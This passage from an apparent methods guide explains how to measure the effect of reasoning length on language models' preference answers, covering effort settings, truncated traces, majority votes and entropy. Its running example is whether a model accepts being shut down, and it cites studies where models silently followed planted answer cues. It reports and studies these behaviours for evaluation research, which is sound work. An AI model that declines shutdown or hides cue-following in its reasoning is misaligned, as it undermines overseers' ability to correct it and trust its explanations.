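Raising the effort setting can change trace length by very different amounts on different models. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), both models tested produced traces of about the same length at high effort as at low effort on arithmetic problems. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that changing the effort level altered average trace length by a factor of at most 1.5 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.7 on Inkling. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model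 from OpenAI, going from medium to high effort multiplied average length by about six.

That experiment planted cues about a preferred answer in a user's message or a tool's output. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS model less often adopted the cued answer without mentioning the cue. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling didn't show this decrease consistently. They may respond differently to reasoning, or their traces may not have lengthened enough to show the effect.

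Effort can also change whether a model reasons at all. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 answered 18 forced-choice questions 40 times each at every effort level. It never reasoned at low or medium effort, but it reasoned in 3.3% of runs at high effort and about a fifth at the highest level. Its answers were about equally concentrated on one option at all levels.

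This doesn't show that reasoning leaves choices unchanged, because most runs at the highest level contained no reasoning. If reasoning moved a run's chance of choosing an option by 15 percentage points, the overall share would move by only about 3. Researchers should report both the number of runs that contained any reasoning and the average number of tokens.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested for confirmation bias across ten topics and found nearly identical results at medium and high effort. This is evidence about the effect of more reasoning only if the high-effort traces were substantially longer. Otherwise, it only shows that changing the effort setting made little difference.

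### Cutting a trace and forcing an answer

Researchers can control the length of a reasoning trace exactly by cutting it short. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) sampled complete traces on planning, maths and science tasks. They kept the first 100 tokens of each planning trace, then the first 200, and so on up to 800, and asked the model for an answer from each fragment. For maths and science, the fragments ranged from 200 to 1,600 tokens. Despite the title, they measured the quality of solutions, not the models' preferences.

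Cutting a reasoning trace at several points lets a researcher compare the same trace at different lengths. Two cuts of one trace share everything up to the earlier cut, whereas two separate runs at different budgets differ by chance from the first token onward.

The drawback of cutting a trace short is that the model has to answer from a point it didn't choose. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) explain in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* that to get an answer, the researcher has to add a token that marks the end of thinking and sometimes a phrase that interrupts the model. The fragment also differs from a trace the model planned to keep short, which might have covered both sides of a question. On the shutdown question, for example, a model might habitually list the reasons for accepting before the objections. Forced answers would then become less accepting as the cut moved later,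 which looks like a directed shift but could come entirely from the order in which the model presents its arguments.

Zhou and colleagues tested for some of these problems using maths questions. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace, closed the copy's thinking section and asked for an answer, while the original continued. Choosing the answer's most probable tokens instead of sampling them changed accuracy by only 0.7 points. In a separate check on 160 truncated traces, 69% gave no answer unless forced. In the rest, the forced and unforced answers agreed on correctness 85.7% of the time, which is reasonable but covers only the traces that were ready to answer.

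### Adding "Wait"

Researchers can also lengthen a trace by appending tokens, often the word "Wait", when the model tries to end it. Valluri and colleagues describe this as one half of budget forcing, a technique that either ends reasoning early or extends it. Extending the trace this way makes it longer than the model would have chosen, which raising the token limit can't do.

But "Wait" may itself push the model away from the answer it has just reached, because in ordinary writing it usually comes before a correction. Suppose 84% of traces on the shutdown question are about to accept, and "Wait" makes 22% of the traces on each side switch. The share that accepts falls to 0.84 × 0.78 + 0.16 × 0.22, or 69%. Doubling the noise produced the same fall in the earlier example, but here a word the researcher added caused it. Repeating the experiment with a blander continuation, such as "Next",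 would show how much the result depends on the word.

Zhou and colleagues tested a much stronger insertion. At 90 points where a maths trace held a correct answer, they added a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and went on to give a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended up correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A forced answer can therefore depend heavily on the last sentence, even when that sentence hardly affects the answer the model reaches if it keeps reasoning. The model may not recover this way when asked about preferences, because it can recheck a calculation but has no comparable way to recheck whether it would mind being shut down.

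### Sorting runs by natural length

The easiest approach is to run the model many times at one setting and compare short traces with long ones. This comparison is observational, because the researcher doesn't decide which traces are long. Whatever made a trace long may also have influenced its answer.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet in which the user and a friend will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The threshold is the model's median estimate when the prompt has no bet. The good cause is above the threshold in half the runs and below it in the other half, so a general habit of guessing high or low cancels out. The bias is 2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the share of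 estimates on the good side. It is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model whose estimates always fall on the good side.

The researchers used nine estimation questions, collected 100 answers per question in each direction, and split each model's runs into five groups by trace length. For most models, longer traces were less biased, which might suggest that more thinking makes a model more objective.

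But the first estimate in a trace could explain both its length and its bias. Most models reasoned for longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side. The first estimate also helped predict the final one. With Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, 92% of traces that started on the good side ended there, compared with 48% of those that started on the bad side.

These facts could make long traces less biased than short ones even if length itself had no effect. Suppose 60% of short traces start on the good side but only 40% of long ones do, and the 92% and 48% figures hold at every length. Then 74% of short traces end on the good side, for a bias of 0.49, compared with 66% of long traces, for a bias of 0.31.

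Betley and colleagues also varied the effort level. Bias was lower at higher effort, both in the donation task and in a task where the model had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. The first estimate can't explain this, because the researcher sets the effort before the trace begins. This is much better evidence than the sorted traces, although the effect may include anything the effort setting changes besides trace length.

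Within individual traces, however, the last estimate was more biased than the first for every model. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce or increase bias on the same task, depending on the comparison. These results can all be true, since higher effort might change how a trace starts or how carefully the model works throughout, while each trace still drifts toward the good cause. Anyone who claims that "longer reasoning reduces bias" needs to specify which comparison they mean.

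### Which traces are still running?

Selection also affects forced answers when a researcher averages only the traces that are still running. Traces on easy questions tend to finish early, so the remaining traces are mostly on harder questions. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that separates this selection effect from real changes in the answers.

Let A(T) be 1 if the answer forced at T tokens is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let τ be the length at which the trace ends. The usual curve shows the accuracy of the traces still running at T:

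M(T) = E[A(T) | τ ≥ T],

where E[… | τ ≥ T] means the average over traces that reach T. At a later point T′, the curve averages a smaller group. To compare like with like, we need one more quantity, which is the accuracy at T of the traces that will go on to reach T′. Adding and subtracting it gives

M(T′) − M(T) = (E[A(T′) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′]) + (E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T]).

The terms in the left-hand brackets are for the same traces at T and T′, so their difference is the change within traces. The terms in the right-hand brackets are for two groups of traces, both at T, so their difference comes only from which traces remain.

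For example, suppose ten traces are running at 1,000 tokens, and seven hold a correct answer. Five of those seven finish before 2,000 tokens. Of the five traces left, two were correct at 1,000 tokens and three are correct at 2,000, because one corrected its answer. The curve falls from 70% to 60%, even though no answer got worse. Accuracy among the surviving traces rose 20 points, from 40% to 60%, but losing the early finishers lowered the curve by 30 points, because at 1,000 tokens the full group was 70% correct and the survivors were only 40% correct.

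Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the accuracy of traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Summing the formula over 512-token intervals gives a gain of 8.5 points within traces and a loss of 16.8 points from changes in which traces were still running. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 20.0 points and the loss 24.4.

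When the analysis was repeated across six models, a second set of maths problems and several other settings, the estimated change within traces was positive in all 11 configurations. In the configuration with a ceiling of 16,384 tokens, the 95% interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so a small decline is possible. One newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, had a rising curve because few of its correct traces dropped out.

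The formula applies unchanged to preferences. Let A(T) be 1 if the forced answer at T is option A and 0 otherwise. M(T) is then the share of running traces that would choose A.

Suppose 100 traces on the shutdown question are still running at 500 tokens, and 84 would accept if forced to answer. By 2,000 tokens, 60 have finished, and 56 of those accept. Of the 40 still running, 28 would accept, both at 500 tokens and at 2,000. No trace has changed its answer, but the share that would accept among running traces has fallen from 84% to 70% because the model tends to stop sooner when it accepts. This drop could be mistaken for a directed shift toward declining.

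Sampling one question many times removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not this kind of selection. A simple safeguard is to keep all 100 traces in the calculation and count each finished trace's final answer at every later length. In the example, the share then stays at 84%.

The change within traces is also a net figure. If 10 of the 40 surviving traces switch from accept to decline and another 10 switch the other way, the net change is zero, although half of the traces have changed their answer. Reporting the switches in each direction separately shows these changes. Even a clear net change applies only to traces that continued without being forced to. Measuring how more reasoning would have affected the traces that ended early requires making them continue.

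### A practical design

For a question about preferences, the safest main comparison is between separate runs at different requested reasoning budgets, with forced answers as a supplement. A small pilot should come first to find settings that produce different amounts of reasoning, since there is no point comparing "medium" with "high" if their traces are the same length.

Suppose a researcher has 40 preference questions, some that the model usually accepts at the low budget and some that it usually declines. The researcher writes three paraphrases of each question, making 120 items, and presents each item with its options in both orders and at three reasoning budgets (none, low and high). Ten samples per combination require 120 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 7,200 calls, or 60 samples per question at each budget.

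Crossing all these factors makes every wording and option order appear equally often at every budget, so their effects can't be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Researchers should also report the results for each option order separately. If they average the two orders, a model that always picks the first option will score exactly 50% and look indifferent, even though it is ignoring the content.

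Temperature should stay the same throughout and be high enough for the answers to vary. *ReasonLab* used temperature 0 and one sample per question, which is sensible for comparing accuracy across thousands of questions but can't measure dispersion. The calls should also run in random order because, as Kraishan notes, a provider can update a model without changing its name. If all the low-budget calls run on Monday and all the high-budget calls on Tuesday, an overnight update will look like an effect of reasoning.

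Counting refusals and unfinished traces separately shows how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 100 high-budget traces give 60 acceptances, 30 declines and 10 with no answer. The acceptance share could be as low as 60% if none of the missing answers would have been acceptances, or as high as 70% if all of them would have been. If the low-budget share was 80% with nothing missing, acceptance fell at the high budget in either case. If the low-budget share was 68%, the missing answers could turn the observed fall into a rise.

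The rule for extracting the final answer from an output also matters, because a model may try several answers before it settles on one. For one prompting method in *ReasonLab*, taking the first answer in the text instead of the last changed measured accuracy by more than 30 points. The rule should be the same at every reasoning budget, and someone should check a sample of long outputs by hand.

Finally, the researcher should log how many tokens each call used but compare runs by the budget requested, because regrouping them by tokens used would bring back the problem with natural length. The token counts show whether the higher budget produced more reasoning, and how much more. If it adds 400 tokens on average and moves the share by 6 points, the average shift is 1.5 points per 100 extra tokens. This figure describes the effect of reasoning only if the budget setting changes nothing else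 that affects the answers.

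## What does a majority vote over traces show?

The design above yields dozens of answers per question at each budget. A majority vote keeps only the most common one, which can then be compared across budgets. Researchers developed this kind of vote, called self-consistency, to get more correct answers on reasoning problems. On preference questions, it can hide a large change in the answers or exaggerate a small one.

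### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting over traces in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompt a model to reason before answering, sample many traces of the same question, and return the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single trace at temperature zero and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples per question.

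Wang and colleagues explain the gain by hypothesizing that correct traces agree more often than incorrect ones, because a problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. This explanation doesn't apply to a question such as whether the model would accept being shut down, which has no right answer for good traces to converge on. Agreement among traces therefore can't show that the winning answer is right.

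The winner of a majority vote is a statistical estimate of the mode, or most probable answer, of the model's answer distribution for one wording at one budget. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, prove guarantees for that estimate, and these guarantees cover only the mode. On a preference question, the vote therefore certifies only which answer the model gives most often.

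Even on maths and science questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, sampled nine traces for each problem in MATH-500. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for a small Qwen model. In such cases, adding traces only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of the same 500 problems. The right answer appeared at least once on 88% of problems, but the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

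### How a vote amplifies a small lead

Suppose a model accepts shutdown in 55% of traces. A majority vote over 101 traces will favor acceptance about 84% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 traces will favor it 99.9% of the time, even though the model still accepts shutdown in only 55% of traces.

This happens because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of traces, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 101 traces, "accept" leads by about 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so chance often reverses the lead. With 1,001 traces, the average lead is 100 and the standard deviation is only about 31.

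| True share of the leading answer | Vote of 101 finds it | Vote of 1,001 finds it | Traces needed to find it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 74% | about 6,800 |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% | about 270 |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | about 65 |
| 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 15 |

Calculating the last column requires the true share, which researchers don't know in practice. But the column does show that halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of traces needed.

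### More than two options

With more options, the important quantity is the margin δ, the gap between the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that, for *k* options and *n* independent traces,

P(the vote misses the mode) ≤ (*k* − 1) × exp(−*n*δ²/2).

Suppose four options have true shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so δ is 0.1. The formula guarantees 95% reliability with about 820 traces. That is far more than the vote really needs, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with the same margin. A normal approximation from the same paper is closer. If the top two shares are p₁ and p₂, the number of traces needed to put the leader ahead of the runner-up 95% of the time is about

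*n* ≈ 2.7 × (p₁ + p₂ − δ²)/δ².

This gives about 190 traces for the four-option example and 270 for a 55–45 split. The four-option question needs fewer, despite having the same margin, because traces that choose the other two options add no noise to the difference between the top two vote counts.

Which answer wins also depends on how much the wrong answers agree with each other. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider a pool of 20 answers to a problem, eight of them correct, and a vote among nine drawn at random. The vote is correct 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. A log of only which answers were correct would not distinguish the two cases.

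On a preference question, this kind of splitting can reverse the result even if the model declines just as often as before. Suppose the shutdown question offers "accept", "accept if the work is saved first" and "decline". At the low budget the shares are 55%, 5% and 40%, so "accept" wins. Longer reasoning leads the model to mention the condition more often, and at the high budget the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Now "decline" wins by ten points, although only the model's use of the condition has changed. This is obvious from the full counts, but a reader who saw only the two winners could conclude that the model had turned against shutdown.

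### Stopping when the lead looks clear

A researcher who keeps checking the tally and stops once one answer is well ahead will name the wrong winner too often, because each check is another opportunity for a convincing lead to appear by chance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, that accounts for the repeated checks.

The stopping rule works like a series of bets. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and, before each new trace, bets on the answer currently in front. One simple bet multiplies the stake by 1.2 if the trace gives that answer and by 0.8 if it gives the runner-up. If the two answers are equally likely, the stake stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the researcher looks. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence of a real lead. The actual rule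 blends bets of many sizes, and a second series of bets compares the leader with all the answers outside the top two. Sampling stops when both stakes are high enough.

This freedom requires extra traces. By the paper's approximation, a 55–45 split takes about 600 traces at a 5% error limit, and a 70–30 split takes about 37. *Best-of-∞* (2025) analyses a different stopping rule and also finds that the number of traces needed scales with one over the margin squared.

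*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer named before sampling begins is the mode. The method doesn't need a list of possible answers, so it suits open-ended preference questions. It has to allow for popular answers that haven't appeared yet, because an answer with a 5% share still has an 8% chance of being absent after 50 traces. The method certifies the named answer only when its share is reliably larger than any unseen answer's could be. *BARS* (2026) adds the option of not naming a majority, which a preference study should also have because many items are too close to call.

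A researcher can run one of these tests at each of two budgets. If each test has a 5% error limit, the chance that either gives a false winner is at most 10%. Different certified winners at the two budgets would then be good evidence that the mode has changed.

### When the winner misleads

Comparing only the winners can exaggerate a shift or hide one. If acceptance falls from 55% to 45%, the winner changes from "accept" to "decline", although the net change is only ten traces in a hundred. With 1,001 traces at each budget, each vote will almost certainly return the more probable answer, and a report that gives only the winners will make this look like a complete reversal. If acceptance falls from 90% to 55%, the winner stays the same, although most of the agreement among traces has gone.

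In the latent model from earlier, a hidden leaning plus noise determines each answer. This model puts these changes on a common scale. The last column below shows how far the average leaning would have to fall to explain each change if the noise stayed constant.

| Share that accepts, low to high budget | Winner | Margin, in points | Fall in leaning, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
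| 55% to 45% | Changes | 10 to 10 | 0.25 |
| 90% to 55% | Stays the same | 80 to 10 | 1.16 |
| 70% to 30% | Changes | 40 to 40 | 1.05 |

On this scale, the drop that doesn't change the winner is more than four times as large as the drop that reverses a 55–45 split.

Votes over fewer traces also produce more false alarms. If the true share is 55% at both budgets, so longer reasoning has no effect, two votes of 101 traces each will still have different winners about 26% of the time.

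It is better to plot three things at each budget: the winner, its margin with an interval for sampling error, and the share of every option. A winner that changes with a clear margin on both sides, as in the fall from 70% to 30%, is evidence of a directed shift, because symmetric noise can't carry a two-option item past 50%. The usual checks for miscounted answers and position bias still apply. (Testing whether the shares themselves differ between budgets needs its own sample-size calculation.)

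When the winner stays the same, a shrinking margin could come from either a weaker leaning or more noise, and a growing margin from either a stronger leaning or less noise. The size of the change can help a little. To take acceptance from 90% to 55% by itself, noise would have to grow about tenfold, but a fall from 90% to 80% needs it to grow only by half. The mirror items described earlier are a better way to tell a change in leaning from a change in noise.

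Researchers should make these plots for each item separately, since totals can hide changes in opposite directions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. For a Qwen model, voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions compared with a single sample, but a few large gains outweighed these losses and raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. Similarly, "accept" could win 30 of 50 items on a preference questionnaire at both budgets even though 10 items had switched in each direction.

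### Which noise does voting remove?

Voting averages out whatever differs from run to run, such as an early random word that sends one trace down an unusual path, but not influences that all the runs share. If the wording makes shutdown sound like a punishment, or if "decline" is always listed first, every trace is affected, and sampling a thousand more will only give a more precise estimate of the shifted distribution.

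Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, formalise this with a result from survey statistics. Let σ_B² be the variance between prompts, which for a preference question could be different wordings of it, and σ_W² the variance between runs of the same prompt. For *n* runs of one prompt, the average answer has variance

σ_B² + σ_W²/*n*.

More runs shrink only the second term. *n* runs are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent observations, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *n* becomes.

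For example, suppose a model accepts shutdown 55% of the time on average across reasonable wordings, and the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then ρ is about 0.04, and 1,001 traces of one wording estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 24 traces that each use a different wording. If the rates follow a bell curve, the model declines more often than it accepts on about three wordings in ten. A researcher who picks one of those wordings and runs a large vote will probably conclude with confidence that the model declines, even though it usually accepts.

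The vote would be right about that wording. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe point out that the standard guarantees hold for independent runs of a fixed prompt, and that the error comes from treating the result as a claim about the model in general. They demonstrated the difference with Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. For each problem, they chose an answer from a pilot sample and tested whether more than half of new traces would reach it. The test certified a majority on 24% of problems, even though, on average across all problems, fewer than half of the traces reached the chosen answer. The outcome measured agreement with the model's own earlier answers, not correctness.

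Separate runs of one prompt do seem to be independent of each other, as the theory assumes. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions on the same maths problems and found almost no correlation between runs beyond what the problem explained (0.0007, where 1 is total dependence). The assumption fails if a researcher saves money by branching many traces from one shared opening, because that opening influences all of them.

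The remedy is to spread the traces over more wordings. In the shutdown example, 1,000 traces of one wording estimate the overall acceptance rate with a standard error of about 10 points, while 50 traces of each of 20 wordings bring it below 3 points. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that one trace per prompt gives the smallest variance if cost depends only on the number of traces. But a preference study also needs repeated traces of each wording to measure how its answers vary, so it makes more sense to sample several traces of each of many wordings.

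Using the same wordings at both budgets, as in the earlier design, makes it valid to compare shares but not majority winners. If longer reasoning lowers acceptance by ten points under every wording, the winner will change for a wording that starts at 55% and ends at 45%, but not for one that starts at 65% and ends at 55%.

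## What do entropy measures show?

Unlike a majority vote, entropy uses the share of every answer. It condenses the shares into one number for how evenly the runs spread over the options. If the possible final answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, their Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Answer entropy, measured in nats when using natural logarithms, is 0 when every run gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, when *K* options are equally common. That maximum is 0.69 nats for two options and 1.61 for five.

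Suppose a model accepts shutdown in 80% of runs at a low reasoning budget and in 20% at a high one. The low-budget entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50 nats. The high-budget entropy is the sum of the same two terms, so it is also 0.50 nats. The model has reversed its usual answer, but the entropy is the same because it depends only on the size of each share, not on which answer the share belongs to.

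A change in entropy doesn't show which answer became more probable either. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reasoning step can lower the entropy of the answer without making the correct answer more probable. In its tests on maths and science questions, lower entropy and a more probable correct answer did not reliably go together in models with only basic training on text, but they generally went together better after further training. On a preference question, a fall in entropy shows only that the model's answers have become more concentrated.

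Even on maths, the size of the fall in entropy can be uninformative about whether a solution is correct. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote one solution to each of 300 school maths problems, and Zhao sampled five continuations after every step. From the first step to the last, entropy fell by an average of 0.59 nats in correct solutions and 0.68 in wrong ones. Some of the wrong solutions had converged quickly on a wrong answer.

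### Adding a distance and a direction

To catch a reversal, a researcher has to compare the two budgets option by option. The simplest measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ(high) − pᵢ(low)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest fraction of runs that would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. For a reversal from 80/20 to 20/80, it is 0.60.

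Jensen-Shannon divergence is a similar measure based on entropy. The researcher mixes the two distributions in equal parts, calculates the entropy of the mixture and subtracts the average entropy of the two originals. The reversal gives an even mixture, so the divergence is 0.69 − 0.50, or 0.19 nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no answers in common.

However, distances have no sign. Moving from 50% acceptance to 80% gives the same total variation (0.30) and the same Jensen-Shannon divergence as moving from 50% to 20%. Showing the direction of a shift also requires a signed difference, either in the share choosing a named option or, on a rating scale, in the mean.

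The table shows all three measures for an invented item on the seven-point shutdown scale. In the 100 low-budget runs, the answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 occur 6, 26, 36, 26 and 6 times, so the mean is 5.0 and the entropy is 1.41 nats.

| High-budget result | Change in entropy | Total variation | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: the whole distribution moves down one point | 0 | 0.36 | −1.0 |
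| Flattening: 20 runs on each answer from 3 to 7 | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Reversal: the counts are mirrored around 4 | 0 | 0.62 | −2.0 |
| Split: 50 runs on 3 and 50 on 7 | −0.71 | 0.88 | 0 |

The split shows another weakness of entropy on rating scales. The standard deviation doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, but the entropy falls by half because the runs now produce only two different answers instead of five. Entropy treats the points on a scale as unordered labels, so it doesn't reflect that 7 is further from 3 than 4 is. Entropy for ratings is therefore best reported with the standard deviation.

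Distances also come out above zero by chance. Two samples of 100 runs each from the table's low-budget distribution differ by an average total variation of about 0.10. With 10 runs in each sample, the average is about 0.3, nearly as large as the true distance for the one-point shift. A researcher can estimate this chance level by shuffling the runs between the two budgets many times and recalculating the distance after each shuffle. The signed difference doesn't have this problem, because random variation raises it as often as it lowers it.

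### Undecided traces and opposed traces

Suppose a model accepts shutdown in half of its runs. Every trace might end with the arguments so evenly balanced that chance decides the final answer, or half the traces might end firmly in favour of accepting and half firmly against. Both cases would give the same split of final answers, and therefore the same entropy and variance.

To distinguish traces that leave the choice open from traces that settle it in opposite directions, let *q* be the chance that the model accepts after a given trace. In the first case, *q* is 0.5 for every trace. In the second, *q* is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest.

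The entropy of the final answer *Y* divides accordingly:

H(Y) = H(Y | trace) + I(Y; trace).

H(Y | trace) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the model has written its trace. The mutual information, I(Y; trace), is how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the same idea to maths problems, to measure how far a chain of reasoning narrows down the correct answer. For a preference, the relevant answer is whichever one the model gives.

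With two options, the variance divides in the same way, and the algebra is short. The overall acceptance rate *p* is the average of *q* over traces. The average of q(1 − q) is *p* minus the average of q², and the average of q² is p² + Var(q). Rearranging gives

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q),

where E means the average over traces. The within-trace part, E[q(1 − q)], is large when individual traces leave the answer open. The between-trace part, Var(q), is large when different traces lead to different answers.

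| | Every trace undecided | Traces certain but opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Share that accepts | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Entropy within traces, H(Y \| trace) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Information from the trace, I(Y; trace) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Variance within traces | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance between traces | 0 | 0.25 |

Longer reasoning can change this division without changing the answer distribution. Suppose the model accepts in 70% of runs at both budgets. At the low budget, it has a 70% chance of accepting after every trace. At the high budget, it always accepts after 70% of traces and never accepts after the other 30%. Every measure based only on the final answers would show no change, even though the model now settles on its answer during the trace rather than after it.

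This division also helps tell plain scatter from a random walk. Noise at the moment of answering adds to the within-trace part, and wandering during the trace adds to the between-trace part. But a large between-trace part doesn't prove a random walk, because it would also appear if each trace came across one of two persuasive arguments.

### Drawing several answers from each trace

Measuring *q* requires a nested design, with several answers drawn from each of many traces. The researcher might sample 100 traces at each budget, stop each one just before its final answer, and have the model answer five times from that point at the usual temperature. The extra answers take little compute because the software can reuse its stored processing of the trace and generate only a few new tokens each time.

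Two answers per trace are enough for a basic version. Two answers drawn after the same trace disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and two drawn after different traces disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The disagreement rate within traces divided by the rate between them is the fraction of the variance that lies within traces. This fraction is 1 for the undecided traces, where both rates are 50%, and 0 for the opposed traces, where the rate within a trace is zero.

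With more answers per trace, it is tempting to calculate each trace's acceptance share and take the variance of those shares as the between-trace part. That overstates it, because a share based on five answers varies by chance. If every trace has *q* = 0.5, the shares will still have a variance of 0.05, a fifth of the total. With *m* answers per trace and observed shares q̂, the corrected estimates are

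within = average of q̂(1 − q̂) × *m*/(*m* − 1),

between = variance of q̂ − within/*m*.

For the undecided traces, the between-trace estimate is then 0.05 − 0.25/5 on average, which is zero as it should be.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, come close to this design on maths problems. They took one completed trace, added an end-of-thinking marker and the words "The final answer is", and had the model answer again. The new answer matched the original on 87.6% of the traces that had ended correctly but only 24.7% of those that had ended wrongly. So a finished trace often doesn't determine the answer, at least on maths problems the model gets wrong. Some of the mismatches may come from the added words, or from switching to always taking the most probable token.

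That switch also limits what we can learn about *q* from the test. If the model has a 51% chance of accepting after some trace, always taking the most probable answer produces "accept" every time. Yu and colleagues also recorded the probabilities of the answer tokens, which could replace repeated sampling for a multiple-choice preference question. If the answer is a single letter, that letter's probability after the trace is *q*, provided the sampling temperature is 1 and the other letters are the only alternatives.

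They also found that the repeated answer added information beyond the agreement among eight separate traces. Combining their within-trace measures with that agreement made the score 4.3% better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. This is evidence that consistency within a trace and consistency between traces differ in practice as well as in algebra.

The value of *q* depends on where the researcher stops the trace. If the last sentence is "So I would accept", the model will almost certainly repeat that, and *q* will be close to 1 however balanced the preceding argument was. Zhou and colleagues' planted errors, described earlier, showed how strongly one late sentence can sway an answer given immediately afterwards. Repeating the measurement without the concluding sentence would show whether the rest of the trace leads to the same answer. The nested design requires access to the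 raw trace, which some providers hide, so it mostly suits open models.

### Grouping free-text answers

Some preference questions are better asked without a list of options. The answers are then sentences, and nearly every run will word its sentence differently, so the entropy of the exact wordings would be close to its maximum even if the model always meant the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023:

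1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare them in pairs, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares of the groups.

A language model usually makes the comparisons in step 2. Researchers mostly use the result to flag answers that are likely to be false, on the theory that a model making up an answer will give a different one each time.

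For preferences, the result depends heavily on how finely the answers are divided into categories. Suppose 20% of runs decline the shutdown and 80% accept it at both budgets, but some of those that accept add the condition "once the user's files are saved". These conditional acceptances make up 5% of all runs at the low budget and 40% at the high budget.

| Entropy in nats | Low budget | High budget |
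|---|---|---|
| Conditional acceptance counts as acceptance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional acceptance is a separate group | 0.69 | 1.05 |

Neither grouping is wrong, but a strict test of mutual implication would produce the lower row, because "I accept once the files are saved" doesn't imply "I accept". A reader might then mistake the rise in that row for growing indecision about shutdown. This risk is greatest when longer reasoning leads to longer answers, since extra details give two answers more ways to differ.

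Mistakes in the comparisons also affect the entropy estimate. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) tested this in simulations where the true entropy was known. The estimation error was usually large when the comparisons separated the groups poorly, and mostly small once the separation passed a threshold.

The safest approach is to pool the answers from both budgets before grouping them, and to hide the budget from whoever or whatever compares them. Each group then means the same thing at both budgets, which is also necessary for the distance measures. A preference study can avoid most of the difficulty by asking the model to end its free-text answer with a choice from a fixed list.

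### Why small samples make entropy look too low

With one run, the estimated entropy is always zero, because the single observed answer has a share of 100%. Larger samples also tend to underestimate entropy, though by less, because chance makes the observed shares more uneven than the true ones and rare answers may not turn up at all. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) explain in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that entropy is a concave function, so the average entropy of many samples can't exceed the entropy of the distribution they come from.

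For *K* options and *n* runs, the estimate is too low by about

(*K* − 1)/(2*n*) nats.

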